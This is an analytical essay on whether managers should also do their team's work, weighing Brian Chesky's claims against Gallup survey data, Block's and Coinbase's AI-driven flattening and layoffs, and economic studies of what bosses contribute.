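### Whether reviewing is enough

In Chesky's examples, engineers and designers have to produce something but the lawyer only has to read, so the examples don't follow a single rule. Managers could get the contact with reality he wants by making a product or by examining it closely.

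Chesky's reason was "You need to have context". Somebody who reads every brief has context, and so does a ward manager who reads the care plans. Doing some of the work may be a surer way to get it, since it is easy to approve work in a review without understanding much of it. But in that case doing the work is a means of getting context, and managers who already understand the work would not need to do it.

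This looser reading fits Chesky's own job, because most of what he describes doing at Airbnb is reviewing. It also makes his claim less interesting, since few people would defend a manager who doesn't understand what the team does, with or without AI. The disputable claim is the strict one, that managers must produce some of the work themselves.

In software, AI has blurred the difference between managing and doing the work. An engineer who sets several AI agents to work on a program hands out tasks, checks the results and sends back what is wrong, much as a manager does. An engineering manager who has returned to programming with Claude Code may write hardly any code by hand. A ward manager who wanted to do some of the team's nursing would still have to care for patients in person.

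### How many managers do no work of their own

In a US survey by Gallup, 97% of managers said they did some individual work in addition to leading others. Taken at face value, that leaves about 3% who only manage. Harter's *Span of Control* puts the median share of time managers spend on individual work at 40%. Allwork.Space covered the findings in *Managers Are Being Stretched Thin As Average Team Size Jumps* on 14 January 2026, almost four months before Chesky's podcast.

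Harter cites official figures of roughly one manager for every 11.5 employees. At that ratio Airbnb, with its 8,200 employees, would have about 700 managers, and 3% of them would be only 21 people. Yet by Chesky's account, many of Airbnb's managers were going back to hands-on work in May, so many must have stopped doing it.

Airbnb may have had more pure people managers than most employers. But Gallup also defined individual work more broadly than Chesky does, counting any task outside a manager's core leadership responsibilities. Harter's examples are a store supervisor who stocks shelves, a bank manager who serves customers, and a research director who works on the team's projects, and all three would satisfy Chesky. But an engineering manager who prepares slides for the board and hasn't written code in years could also reasonably report individual work. So the share of managers who do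 none of their team's own work is probably above 3%, though nobody seems to have measured it.

The 40% is also rough, because managers estimated it themselves and often do both jobs at once. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) allows for an assistant manager in a shop who supervises employees while serving customers. That person would find it hard to say how much of their time they spent managing.

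Official employment statistics don't help much in counting pure people managers. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2018 SOC User Guide Classification Principles and Coding Guidelines* (2017), people in fields such as sales, office work and manufacturing count as first-line supervisors only if they spend at least 80% of their time supervising. The rest are counted with the workers they supervise. Even those who count as supervisors may spend up to a fifth of their time on other work. An older version of the rules also grouped supervisors of professional and technical workers with their staff, because they usually had a similar background, so an engineer leading six others could be counted as an engineer.

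The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *About one in five workers have supervisory role* (2000) put team leaders at about 9% of full-time workers, first-line supervisors at 10%, second-line managers at 2%, and the executives above them at under 1%. Most people with any authority over others were therefore close to the front line, where a manager can easily help with the team's work. Pure people managers probably make up a larger share of the higher levels, but those levels have far fewer jobs.

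Many frontline supervisors have done the work they now oversee. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 65% of them said they got the role through their performance or years of experience on the front line, and 30% through supervisory skills or experience. If Chesky is right, most of them would have to keep up or refresh old skills rather than learn a new trade.

The number of managers Chesky's claim covers depends on how he defines a pure people manager. If he means only those who do no individual work, he is predicting the end of a job that hardly exists outside some large companies. If he means everyone who mostly manages, he is predicting trouble for more than half of American managers, since half spend less than 40% of their time on individual work. That bold forecast would include the managers Gallup thinks have the balance right. Harter told HR Brew (2026) that managers should spend most of their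 time managing people and no more than 40% on individual work.

Gallup based that limit partly on managers' engagement, meaning their involvement in and enthusiasm for their work. Those below 40% tended to be more engaged than the average manager, whatever the size of their team. Those above it tended to be less engaged, especially if they had larger teams. These are correlations, and engagement doesn't show whether a manager's job will last. But they suggest that adding individual work to a manager's job can lower engagement, a drawback Chesky didn't mention.

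### Larger teams

This drawback matters more as teams grow. Harter reports that the average US manager had 10.9 direct reports in 2024 and 12.1 in 2025. The 2025 figure is nearly 50% higher than Gallup's first measurement in 2013, according to Harter, which implies an average of about eight that year.

The average is misleading, though, because a few very large teams pull it up. The median has stayed at five or six. About two-thirds of managers have fewer than ten direct reports, and 37% have fewer than five. Only 13% have 25 or more, but together they must supervise more than a quarter of all the surveyed managers' direct reports. Gallup attributes much of the latest rise in the average to this group, whose share of managers grew by two percentage points in a year.

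Managers with a lot of their own work mostly lead small teams. Of those who spend more than 40% of their time on their own work, nearly half have fewer than five direct reports and about three-quarters have fewer than ten. Drawing on its experience with clients, McKinsey suggests three to five direct reports for a player-coach with a lot of individual responsibility, and 15 or more for a manager who does almost nothing but manage standardised work. Managers have less time for their direct reports when they spend much of the week on their own work.

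This is a problem for Chesky, who wants managers to do more of the work and companies to have fewer layers. Suppose every manager in his imaginary company of 7,000, including the chief executive, had three to five direct reports, like McKinsey's player-coaches. The company would need five to seven layers of managers below the chief executive, close to the seven, eight or nine he complained about. With only three layers, each manager would need about nine direct reports, and with two layers, about 19. McKinsey expects a manager with eight to ten direct reports to have a moderate amount of individual work, and one with 15 or more to have almost none.

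Some technology companies want managers to do hands-on work while also leading large teams. *The rise of the Silicon Valley player-coach* (Nusca, 2026) reported that Coinbase wants player-coaches with 15 or more direct reports each, and that one new engineering team at Meta has 50 employees per manager. A manager with 15 reports and a share of the coding has to give up some other work, and Chesky has already suggested dropping one-on-ones.

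## Whether AI can do the coordinating work of managers

A manager with 15 direct reports would have more time if AI did some of the managing. A few technology executives go further and argue that AI can do enough of it for companies to remove most of their management layers. They say these layers exist mainly to carry information between the top of a company and the people doing the work, and that each layer delays or distorts some of it. They argue that AI can carry the same information faster and more completely.

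Chesky accepts some of this. He complains about what gets lost between layers of management and expects AI to inform him on demand, but he hasn't argued that AI can coordinate everybody else's work. Jack Dorsey, who co-founded Twitter and now runs Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, has argued that it can. The fullest version of the argument is *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay Dorsey published with Roelof Botha on 31 March 2026. Botha is a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia and sits on Block's board, so both authors have a stake in the company they hold up as a model.

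### Block's "world model"

Dorsey and Botha begin their essay with the Roman army. Eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten tents made a century, six centuries made a cohort, and ten cohorts made a legion of about 5,000 men. They treat this as a system for routing information, built around the limit that one leader can manage only three to eight people. A larger organisation therefore needs more layers of management, which slow information down. Some companies have tried to do without these layers. The shoe retailer Zappos abolished management titles and lost many of its staff, and the game developer Valve struggled to extend its flat structure beyond a few hundred people. Dorsey and Botha think these attempts failed because no technology could do the coordinating.

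They propose to do it with a "world model", a continuously updated picture of the company that AI builds from company records. Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, discussions, code and plans already exist in a form that software can read. From these records, AI is supposed to work out what people are building, what is holding them up and where the company's resources are going. Dorsey and Botha write that in a traditional company, managers are responsible for knowing these things about their teams and relaying them up and down the chain of command.

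Another world model covers customers and is based on their payment data. AI then combines Block's existing services to suit each customer. In one of the essay's examples, it detects that a restaurant is heading for a seasonal cash shortage, puts together a short-term loan and offers it before the owner thinks to ask. No product manager has decided to build that offer. When the AI can't meet a customer's need because Block lacks the necessary service, Block knows what to build next.

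The plan leaves people three roles. Individual contributors (ICs) build and run the system. A directly responsible individual (DRI) owns a particular problem, such as the loss of merchants in one part of the market. The DRI might own it for 90 days and can call on people from several teams. Player-coaches help others develop while still writing code, building models or designing. None of these roles consists only of managing people, and Dorsey and Botha see no need for a permanent layer of middle managers.

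In this plan, AI takes over only part of a manager's work. It keeps people informed and their work aligned, while DRIs handle strategy and priorities and player-coaches look after people. Someone still has to decide which problems get a DRI. The essay gives DRIs "full authority" to pull in the resources they need, but doesn't explain what happens when two of them want the same engineer. In most companies, a manager above both would decide.

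### What managers know

A historical example in the essay doesn't quite fit the idea that management layers exist to carry information. After Napoleon defeated the Prussians at Jena in 1806, reformers created a General Staff of trained officers, which Dorsey and Botha describe as middle management before the term existed. These officers passed on information, but the army also needed them for their skills. They planned operations, and one of the reformers wanted them to supply talents that incompetent generals lacked.

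The Roman example is also weak support for a natural limit of eight, because a centurion had ten tent leaders below him and a legion had ten cohorts.

Economists have explained hierarchy as a way to share expertise. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), Luis Garicano modelled a firm in which some problems come up often and others rarely. Training everyone to solve the rare ones would be wasteful, so workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the others to a manager, who passes the rarest further up. Each worker needs help only occasionally, so one manager can help many workers.

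In this kind of model, a manager's span is the number of workers the manager can support, which equals the hours the manager has for helping divided by the hours of help each worker needs. Suppose each worker meets 40 problems a week, can't solve four of them, and needs half an hour of help with each of those four. Each worker then needs two hours of help, so a manager with 40 hours available can support 20 workers. If an AI assistant lets workers solve half the problems they used to take to the manager, the same manager can support 40.

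AI could therefore flatten a company without any world model, by answering questions that staff used to take to their boss. An assistant can find a bug or explain a tax rule without information about what the rest of the company is doing. The problems that still reach the manager will tend to be hard, though, so the manager has to know the work well.

Garicano's model gives Chesky better support than Dorsey's essay does. In the model, a manager who can't help with the team's problems has no function. But that is partly because it leaves out most of the other things managers do, such as hiring, settling conflicts and dealing with people who aren't trying, so it can't show that those tasks have no value.

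Some executives object to layers of management for reasons that have little to do with information. *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026) quotes Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, on well-intentioned middle managers who "want to put their fingerprint on everything". A company with that problem can give its staff more authority, with or without AI.

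### More freedom for staff, or less

Making information easier to get doesn't always shift decisions from managers to the people doing the work. Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen examined this in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), using data on American and European manufacturers. They distinguished technology that helps people find things out for themselves from technology that makes it easier to consult somebody else.

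Plant managers tended to have more autonomy where they had software that gave them better data, as did production workers with computer-aided design and manufacturing tools. Both kinds of software were also associated with wider spans of control. Where companies had intranets, however, workers and plant managers tended to have less autonomy. When it is easy to consult head office, it can make more of the decisions. The study covers factories using the software of about twenty years ago, so it is weak evidence for the size of AI's effects, but its distinction between software that gives people information and software that makes communication easier is still useful.

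AI can move decisions down to employees or up to executives. An engineer who asks an AI assistant why a program is failing can fix it without going to a manager. A chief executive who asks AI what 7,000 people did this week can start making decisions that used to be made by someone three layers down. Dorsey and Botha want employees to act on the world model without waiting for a chain of command, while Chesky mostly talks about getting information himself. Both Block and Airbnb might lose layers of management this way, but Block's staff would gain freedom and Airbnb's might lose some.

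LeadDev's *Coinbase flattens management and trims workforce in AI-driven restructure* (2026) quotes two technology leaders who were sympathetic to flattening, with conditions. Hywel Carver, founder of the training company Skiller Whale, said that fewer layers speed up companies that make decisions at the top. He added that with AI, developers have to remember less about the code and technology chiefs less about the company, so both can take a broader view. Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre thought removing layers helps particularly where they "mainly exist to relay information or dilute accountability". Some layers do little else, and a company could probably find them by asking what each manager decided last month.

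### What the records leave out

Information is lost as it passes through layers of management. If each handover preserved 90% of a message, 59% would survive five handovers, against 73% for three. But managers also leave information out on purpose. Condensing ten people's week into one page omits most of what happened, which is useful to a chief executive who couldn't read it all. The harm comes from leaving out the wrong things. An AI system that summarises the work of 7,000 people has to leave out far more than any single manager does, so it needs good judgement about what matters as well as access to everything.

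Some of what managers know never gets into the records. Torniai, in *Intelligence Over Hierarchy*, points out that an experienced technician may know from the sound of a machine that a bearing is failing before the sensors show a problem. A payments company has less of this knowledge than a factory, but it has some. Dorsey and Botha concede that a model can't perceive trust or "the feeling in a room", and they leave ethical and high-stakes decisions to people.

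Employees may also write differently once they know that AI reads everything and reports it to the chief executive, because they have a reason to describe their projects as on schedule even when they aren't. People sometimes tell a manager about a problem in private because nobody will write it down. If a company gives up those conversations, its leaders may know less about what is happening in it, however good its software is.

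Torniai also asks who would notice if the model's priorities drifted, and how a DRI could challenge its recommendation without a formal way to escalate. Managers make mistakes too, but in a company with several managers, one can catch another's mistake. If everyone gets their context from the same world model, they can all make the same mistake.

### Developers who did less project management

Some of the most direct evidence on AI and coordination comes from open-source software, which people write in public and often without pay. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann and co-authors studied GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code. GitHub gave free access to the maintainers of its most popular open-source projects, so the researchers could compare developers who narrowly qualified with similar developers who narrowly missed out.

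When the developers had access to Copilot, the share of their activity that went to coding rose by about 12%, and the share that went to project management fell by about 25%. They also worked more on their own and less with other people.

Copilot at that time completed lines of code and didn't coordinate anybody. The developers seem to have done less coordinating because they needed less from each other. This is good evidence that AI can reduce the coordination a piece of work requires, but not that AI can do the coordinating. Open-source maintainers have no employees to appraise or dismiss, and some of the project management they dropped may have fallen to other people or gone undone. Today's agents are far more capable than Copilot was then, which could make the effect larger.

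Smaller teams would also reduce the need for coordination. In *Coexisting with AI*, Chiang reports a Block executive's account that feature teams that used to have 14 people might now have four, plus a $2,000 budget for AI use. Fourteen people form 91 pairs who may have to keep each other informed, while four people form only six. According to the same account, Block now develops software in squads of one to six people, has cut its management layers by 50–60%, and holds 70–80% fewer meetings. These are second-hand figures from an executive defending a reorganisation, but one would expect smaller teams to hold fewer meetings even without a world model.

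A company with hundreds of such squads still has to stop them from duplicating or breaking each other's work. AI that tracks everything could help a great deal with that, but this part of the argument has the least evidence behind it.

### The arithmetic of fewer layers

To have fewer layers, a company has to give each manager more direct reports, however good AI becomes at carrying information. In a company of 7,000 where every manager has the same number of direct reports, the number of managers is about 7,000 divided by that number, because everyone except the chief executive has exactly one manager.

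| Direct reports per manager | Levels below the chief executive | Management layers among them | Managers | Weekly half-hour one-on-ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 4 | about 1,170 | 3 hours |
| 15 | 4 | 3 | about 470 | 7.5 hours |
| 19 | 3 | 2 | about 370 | 9.5 hours |

The lowest level consists of ICs, which is why there is always one management layer fewer than there are levels.

Raising each manager's direct reports from 6 to 15 removes 700 management jobs but only one layer. Each extra level multiplies the number of people a hierarchy can hold by the number of direct reports per manager, so a company has to roughly square that number to halve its levels. Larger teams therefore do more to reduce the number of managers than to shorten the route to the chief executive.

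Companies with very many layers are an exception, but they don't need AI to fix the problem. If 7,000 people work under seven, eight or nine layers, as Chesky complains, the average manager has only two or three direct reports. Managers could handle teams of eight long before chatbots existed, and with teams that size the company would need only four layers.

Managing 15 or more people becomes difficult when the manager also has to produce work. If a player-coach works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them on individual work, the most that Gallup recommends, 24 hours are left for managing. That averages four hours a week per person for 6 direct reports, including one-on-ones, but only about an hour and a half for 15. Giving 15 people four hours each would take 60 hours a week, in addition to the manager's individual work.

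The manager is then 36 hours short. Dropping the one-on-ones, as Chesky suggests, would save 7.5 of them. AI would have to save the rest, or the staff would get less attention. AI could plausibly save many of those hours if the manager had been spending them on progress reports and routine questions. If those hours went to judging work and helping people improve, a player-coach with 15 direct reports will probably do less of both.

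### Block's cuts

Dorsey had already dismissed thousands of people when he published his theory. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, dated 26 February 2026, he announced that the company would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He wrote that AI tools let a much smaller team do more and do it better, and that he expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year.

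Block let people go before it had finished building the system that was supposed to do the coordinating, so it couldn't yet know whether a world model worked. In the letter, Dorsey listed four things Block would now concentrate on building, including an intelligence model to "fully orchestrate the company's operations". Five weeks later, he and Botha said Block was in the early stages of the transition and that they expected parts of it to break.

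The cut was also too big to consist mainly of managers. If Block's managers averaged six direct reports, about 1,700 of its 10,000 employees were managers. Dismissing all of them would have accounted for less than half of the 4,000 jobs cut.

Dorsey's account of how he chose the number hardly mentions managers either. According to *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026), he and his colleagues tried new AI models over the Christmas holidays, then asked how few people Block needed to keep its services running, satisfy regulators, and meet its promises to investors while rebuilding the company around AI. They went from exploring the idea to carrying it out in three weeks. They kept some extra staff in case they made mistakes, which Dorsey said they did.

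Dorsey also wants fewer layers. He told the investor Brian Halligan, in Sequoia's interview *Jack Dorsey*, that there were at most five people between him and anyone else at Block, and that he hoped to bring that down to two or three this year. With 6,000 employees, five intermediaries require an average of only a little over four direct reports per manager, three require about nine, and two require 18. Ideally, Dorsey said, all 6,000 would report to him, though half an hour a week with each would take 3,000 hours a week. Chesky considered the same arrangement for Airbnb and dismissed it as extreme.

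### AI or cost-cutting

Block had reasons to cut staff that were unrelated to AI. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reported that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. The shares had fallen 76% in five years, according to Axios' *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs*, and rose by as much as 25% on news of the cuts. Less than three weeks earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that up to 10% of staff could lose their jobs in annual performance reviews.

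Dorsey admitted part of this. Fox Business' *Jack Dorsey cuts nearly half of Block workforce amid major AI overhaul* quotes a post in which he wrote that Block had "over-hired during covid" because he built separate organisations for Square and Cash App. He said he had corrected that in mid-2024, and that the over-hiring explanation overlooked how much more complicated the business had become.

Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief, denied that the company had been bloated and pointed to its gross profit per employee. *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) puts this at about $500,000 in 2019, $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, with $2 million expected in 2026. The last increase comes mostly from the cuts. Block's forecast gross profit of $12.2 billion for 2026 is about $2 million each for 6,000 people, but would still have been about $1.2 million each for 10,000.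 The earlier doubling is better evidence that Block was becoming more productive, although by 2025 it had also cut staff and was lending much more.

Tech Brew's *The headcount hard reset* (2026) reported that some people saw the announcement as a serious warning, while others saw it as "AI-washing", or blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. Both groups may be partly right. Block may have been overstaffed, and AI may also have let it cut more jobs than it otherwise would have.

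### Block since February

Block has kept growing without the 4,000 people. Its gross profit rose 24% in the last quarter before the cuts, 27% in the first quarter of 2026, and 22% in the third, though the first quarter was mostly over when Dorsey announced the cuts. If the people he dismissed had been essential to daily operations, there would probably be some sign of it by now.

The company's software figures are impressive too. In Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed on 7 May, Dorsey reported that each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many code changes in mid-April as in January. If 40% of the engineers had left by then, the total still rose by about half. Code changes vary hugely in size and value, but Block also reported fewer incidents after changes. An AI system called Builderbot was making 15% of production changes almost by itself; a person decided only whether to release them.

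All of this concerns producing and checking code. Block has published much less about coordination, such as how long decisions take, how often teams duplicate work, and whether individual contributors know what other teams are doing.

The financial results are even harder to connect with flatter management. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the 92% jump in adjusted operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending business. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, also mention steady consumer spending. Product development spending fell 11% from a year earlier, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), which interprets this as a sign that AI is making up for the lost staff. But this spending fell much less than headcount, perhaps because product teams lost fewer people than other departments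 or because AI tools used up some of the savings.

Within weeks, Block had taken back a few of the more than 4,000 people it laid off. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) counted about four by mid-March, including one who said that Block had blamed the layoff on a clerical error. In two other cases, according to Particle.news' *Block Rehires At Least Four Workers After 4,000 Layoffs*, a recruiter returned after a manager appealed as far up as Dorsey, and a technical lead got some teammates back by arguing that critical work was understaffed. Block's leaders learned what they had missed from people who knew the teams and were willing to argue for them. HCAMag's *Inside Block's major lay-off* reported that current and former staff insisted AI couldn't replace the people who had gone.

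On 4 November, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, relaying a report by Business Insider, lists customer operations, risk operations and a department for learning and content. Block didn't disclose how many people it was dismissing. In February, Dorsey had defended one big cut by arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. The internal message mentioned "better tools" for routine tasks and changes to some reporting lines, but didn't name AI.

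Block has begun selling a version of its internal AI tools to other companies under the name Builderlab. 商傳媒 quotes Dorsey as saying Block built the product because the company needed it. That may well be true, but he now has a commercial reason to persuade other companies that people and AI agents can coordinate their work on Block's software.

### Coinbase

Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, applied the argument more directly to managers. On 5 May 2026, the day Chesky's podcast came out, its chief executive Brian Armstrong announced that it would cut 14% of its staff (just under 700 people). *Coinbase didn’t just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company would have at most five layers below the top, each leader would have at least 15 direct reports, and player-coaches would replace "pure managers". Some teams might consist of one person directing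 AI agents that do the work of engineers, designers and product managers.

Armstrong's reasoning was close to Dorsey's. He wrote that layers "slow things down and create coordination tax", and that he was rebuilding Coinbase "as an intelligence", a phrase Dorsey and Botha had used five weeks earlier.

His limit on layers is easy to meet. A company of about 4,300 people, roughly what Coinbase would have after the cuts, can fit into five levels with a little over five direct reports per manager. His rule of fifteen direct reports per manager is much stricter, and would leave Coinbase with fewer than 300 managers. If its managers averaged six before, which is only a guess, it used to have more than 800. Flattening could therefore account for most of the jobs Coinbase cut, unlike at Block.

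But Armstrong also gave the downturn in cryptocurrency as a reason. Coinbase earns much of its money from trading, so falling prices and quieter markets quickly reduce its revenue. It would have had a reason to save money in May even without AI. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some chief executives present layoffs as a gain in efficiency because investors react better to that than to bad business news. The downturn can explain why Coinbase wanted a smaller payroll, but not why Armstrong wanted the remaining managers to code, since he could have saved the money without that change.

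Events since then provide little evidence of whether the new structure works. *Coinbase Cut 700 Jobs to Build ‘AI-Native Pods’* (Ellison, 2026), which seems to be machine-written, reports that Coinbase had a seven-hour outage three days after the announcement and posted a quarterly loss of $394 million the same week. The article attributes the outage to overheating at an Amazon data centre, although critics linked it to the layoffs. More managers at Coinbase wouldn't have prevented the overheating. The loss must come from a quarter that ended before the cuts.

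A recovery in cryptocurrency would be a better test, because Coinbase could then afford more managers. If it hired hundreds of engineers and still gave each leader 15 or more direct reports, it would be hard to dismiss its use of player-coaches as a way to save money in a bad year.

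## Whether a manager must also do the team's work

Coinbase's player-coaches have to write code as well as lead people, and Chesky wants the same from engineering managers everywhere. Fortune (2025) reported that after Jony Ive advised him to manage people through the work, Chesky removed managers who weren't deeply involved in it and chose only highly skilled experts to lead Airbnb's main functions.

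An expert can be deeply involved in the work without producing any of it, for example by reviewing other people's code all day. Managing people through the work could mean at least three things. A company might want an engineering manager to have expertise, so that the manager could write the team's software if necessary. It might want current contact with the work, which a retired programmer lacks, so that the manager reads the code and knows this week's problems. Or it might want output, so that the manager writes some of the code customers use.

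When Chesky rebuilt his executive team, he asked for expertise and contact with the work, but his rule that engineering managers must code requires them to produce work themselves. He puts the value of managing people at zero, though economists have spent years measuring it.

### Supervisors who teach and motivate

In *The Value of Bosses*, Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2012) tested whether managing people adds anything by checking whether workers' speed depended on which boss they had. They used records from a large service company for June 2006 to May 2010. Computers logged how many customer transactions each of 23,878 workers completed per hour, and which of 1,940 bosses each worker had that day. Workers changed bosses several times a year, so the economists could compare the same person's speed under different bosses.

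The bosses made a large difference. A typical team had nine workers, who each handled about ten transactions an hour. Replacing a boss at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th raised the whole team's output by about 12 transactions an hour, slightly more than an extra worker would have added.

Those figures count only the workers' transactions, so whatever a boss contributed came from managing. The bosses mainly taught and motivated people, and generally didn't hire or assign tasks. They probably knew the job, since the economists visited similar companies and saw bosses sitting beside workers to teach them the task. The study is good evidence that managers can add value without producing anything themselves, but it doesn't show that they can do so without expertise.

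An average boss's contribution is harder to measure because every team had a boss. Lazear and colleagues assumed that a boss at the 10th percentile is worth as much as a worker at the 90th, who handles about 12 transactions an hour. On that assumption, an average boss adds about 18 transactions an hour, or 1.75 times an average worker's output.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the effect of making a boss a player-coach. Suppose the boss spends 40% of the week handling transactions, the most individual work that Gallup recommends for managers. Working as fast as one of the best workers, the boss would add about five transactions an hour. If the value of the boss's managing fell in proportion to the time taken from it, the team would lose about seven, a small net loss for the company. The loss would be smaller if the boss gave up the least useful managing first, or if doing the work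 made the boss a better teacher, which is roughly what Chesky believes.

The study also bears on how large teams should be. A boss can help workers one at a time or all at once, and Lazear and colleagues estimated that these bosses split their help about equally between the two. In their model, the benefit to each worker is divided by the team's size raised to the power of 0.3. Going from 6 direct reports to 15 would cut the benefit per worker by about 24%, but the total benefit would nearly double because more people receive it. This result favours large teams under good managers, but it may not hold for teams much bigger than nine or for work less routine than customer transactions.

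### People skills at a technology company

Chesky could reasonably object that serving customers at a computer isn't much like designing software. In *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards*, Hoffman and Tadelis (2018) studied a setting closer to his own, a large technology company at some point between 2011 and 2015. They left out its customer service staff, and engineers made up more than a third of the remaining sample.

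The company asked employees each year whether they agreed with six statements about their manager. These covered whether the manager sets clear expectations, coaches people continuously, supports their careers, consults them on decisions, keeps the team positive in difficult times and deserves their trust. None concerned technical ability, so a manager could score well on all six and still be the kind of mentor or professor Chesky complained about.

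Moving from a manager with a score at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th predicted a 60% reduction in employee turnover. At the company's average rate, a team of nine lost somebody about every eight months. The relationship was also strong among the high performers the company most wanted to keep.

The 60% figure depends on a correction for noise in the survey. A manager who scored ten points above the others one year scored only about four points above them the next, so Hoffman and Tadelis used each year's score to correct the other. Without the correction, the same difference in scores predicts a reduction of a little under 30%. Managers at this company also chose many of their own staff, so a good score might partly reflect a team that was already content. But the pattern held for new employees whose managers were scored before those employees arrived, and for managers who moved to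 another location or function.

Apart from retention, Hoffman and Tadelis found no reliable link between better people managers and performance ratings, pay growth or promotions when they compared each employee with that same employee at other times. Chesky could take this as support, since these managers seem to have made people stay without making them better at their jobs. But the ratings are a weak measure of the work, because managers help to set them, and keeping a good engineer is valuable in itself. Chesky lost almost an entire executive team while changing how he managed, and he seems to consider turnover less harmful than most companies do.

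Google reached a similar view of its own managers in the late 2000s, in an internal study called Project Oxygen. Analysts compared the company's best and worst managers and listed eight habits of good ones in order of importance. Being a good coach came first, and having the technical skills to advise the team came last.

That ranking doesn't show that technical skill hardly matters in a manager, though people often cite it as proof. Almost all of Google's engineering managers could presumably program already, so programming skill would do little to separate the good ones from the bad, just as height does little to separate good professional basketball players from bad ones. Technical skill also ranked above everything Google left off the list. But Google valued it because it helped managers give advice, which is a reason for managers to have expertise in the team's work rather than to do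 it themselves.

### One-on-ones and finding people the right job

Chesky's prediction that people with lots of recurring one-on-ones won't survive is one of the few specific enough to compare with data. *Making the Invisible Hand Visible* (Minni, 2025) uses ten years of personnel records on more than 200,000 white-collar workers and 30,000 managers at a consumer goods multinational, in about 100 countries.

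Minni needed to identify good managers before they had any effect on their staff, so she chose those who had become managers unusually young, about a quarter of all managers, and called them high-flyers. The company regularly moves managers between teams to further the managers' own careers, and workers have no say in it. She could therefore compare workers who went from an ordinary manager to a high-flyer with workers who went from one ordinary manager to another.

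Seven years later, the workers who had gained a high-flyer earned 13% more than the others. They had also made 40% more sideways moves within the company, such as from customer service to logistics. Minni attributes 64% of the extra pay to these moves. The raises at least partly reflected better performance, because field salespeople who gained a high-flyer also sold more. After three years their sales were 0.35 standard deviations higher, enough to move a seller from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

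The gains lasted even when a worker later went back to an ordinary manager. In the service company that Lazear and colleagues studied, by contrast, only about a quarter of a boss's effect, relative to other bosses, remained a year after the worker moved to a new one. A worker who has found a suitable job keeps it when the manager leaves, but no longer gets that manager's encouragement.

High-flyers spent 19% more time than other managers in one-on-one meetings with their staff. Their recorded strengths were more often in strategy and developing talent than in managing projects. In interviews, workers described good managers as mentors who gave them feedback and looked for opportunities that suited them. The managers with the best results had habits close to those Chesky said would not survive.

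This doesn't prove that the meetings caused the results. High-flyers differed from other managers in many ways, and the 19% doesn't show how often they met each person or what they discussed. Still, private conversations would probably help, because an employee in the wrong job is unlikely to say so in a group review with the chief executive present. Chesky's best argument against one-on-ones is that a leader who hears one side alone tends to agree with it. That is a concern for decisions about products and budgets, but much less so when the subject is the employee's own career.

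Minni found that the gains were largest where the company had a wide variety of jobs, so a company the size of Airbnb might gain less. But Chesky expects AI to change everyone's job. If he is right, many employees will need a different place in the company, and somebody who knows them well will have to help them find it.

### Bosses who could do the job themselves

None of this shows that a manager can do without expertise. In the best-known research in favour of expert bosses, published in 2017, the economists Benjamin Artz, Amanda Goodall and Andrew Oswald studied about 35,000 employees in the United States and Britain. They measured a boss's competence partly by asking workers whether the boss could do their job if necessary. Competence measured this way predicted job satisfaction better than anything else they measured, including pay. When they followed the same workers over time, even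 those who stayed in the same job became more satisfied if their boss became more competent.

Happy workers may think more highly of their bosses, so some of the effect could run the other way. Satisfaction is also different from productivity. But workers were asked whether their boss could do the job, not whether the boss did any of it, so the question matches expertise almost exactly.

Goodall has found similar patterns among people at the top of organisations. In a 2011 study of leading American hospitals, those with a doctor as chief executive had quality scores about 25% higher than those run by professional managers. Better hospitals may find it easier to attract doctors who can lead, which she couldn't rule out because she compared hospitals at only one point in time. A hospital chief executive who trained as a doctor may also have stopped treating patients years ago.

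Her work with Oswald and Lawrence Kahn on professional basketball separates expertise from output more clearly. They found that outstanding players went on to become more successful coaches, often about twenty years after their best seasons. A basketball coach watches every game and knows the players' work in detail but does not play, and a team that made its coach play would usually lose. The coach is a leader with expertise and contact with the work but no output.

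### When the best seller becomes the manager

*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) tests whether companies do well by promoting whoever is best at the job, as they might if expertise helps managers. It studies salespeople, whose performance is unusually easy to measure. The title refers to a satirical idea from 1969 that employees rise until they reach a job they can't do. The data cover 38,843 sales workers at 131 American companies from 2005 to 2011, 1,553 of whom became managers during that time.

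Companies strongly favoured their best sellers when choosing managers, but the better someone had sold before promotion, the less their team improved afterwards. Benson and colleagues estimated that if companies had promoted people only for their potential as managers, they could have had managers who were 30% better, measured by what they added to their teams' sales. The number of colleagues a salesperson had shared sales with was a useful sign of that potential, and companies gave it more weight when the new manager would lead a large team.

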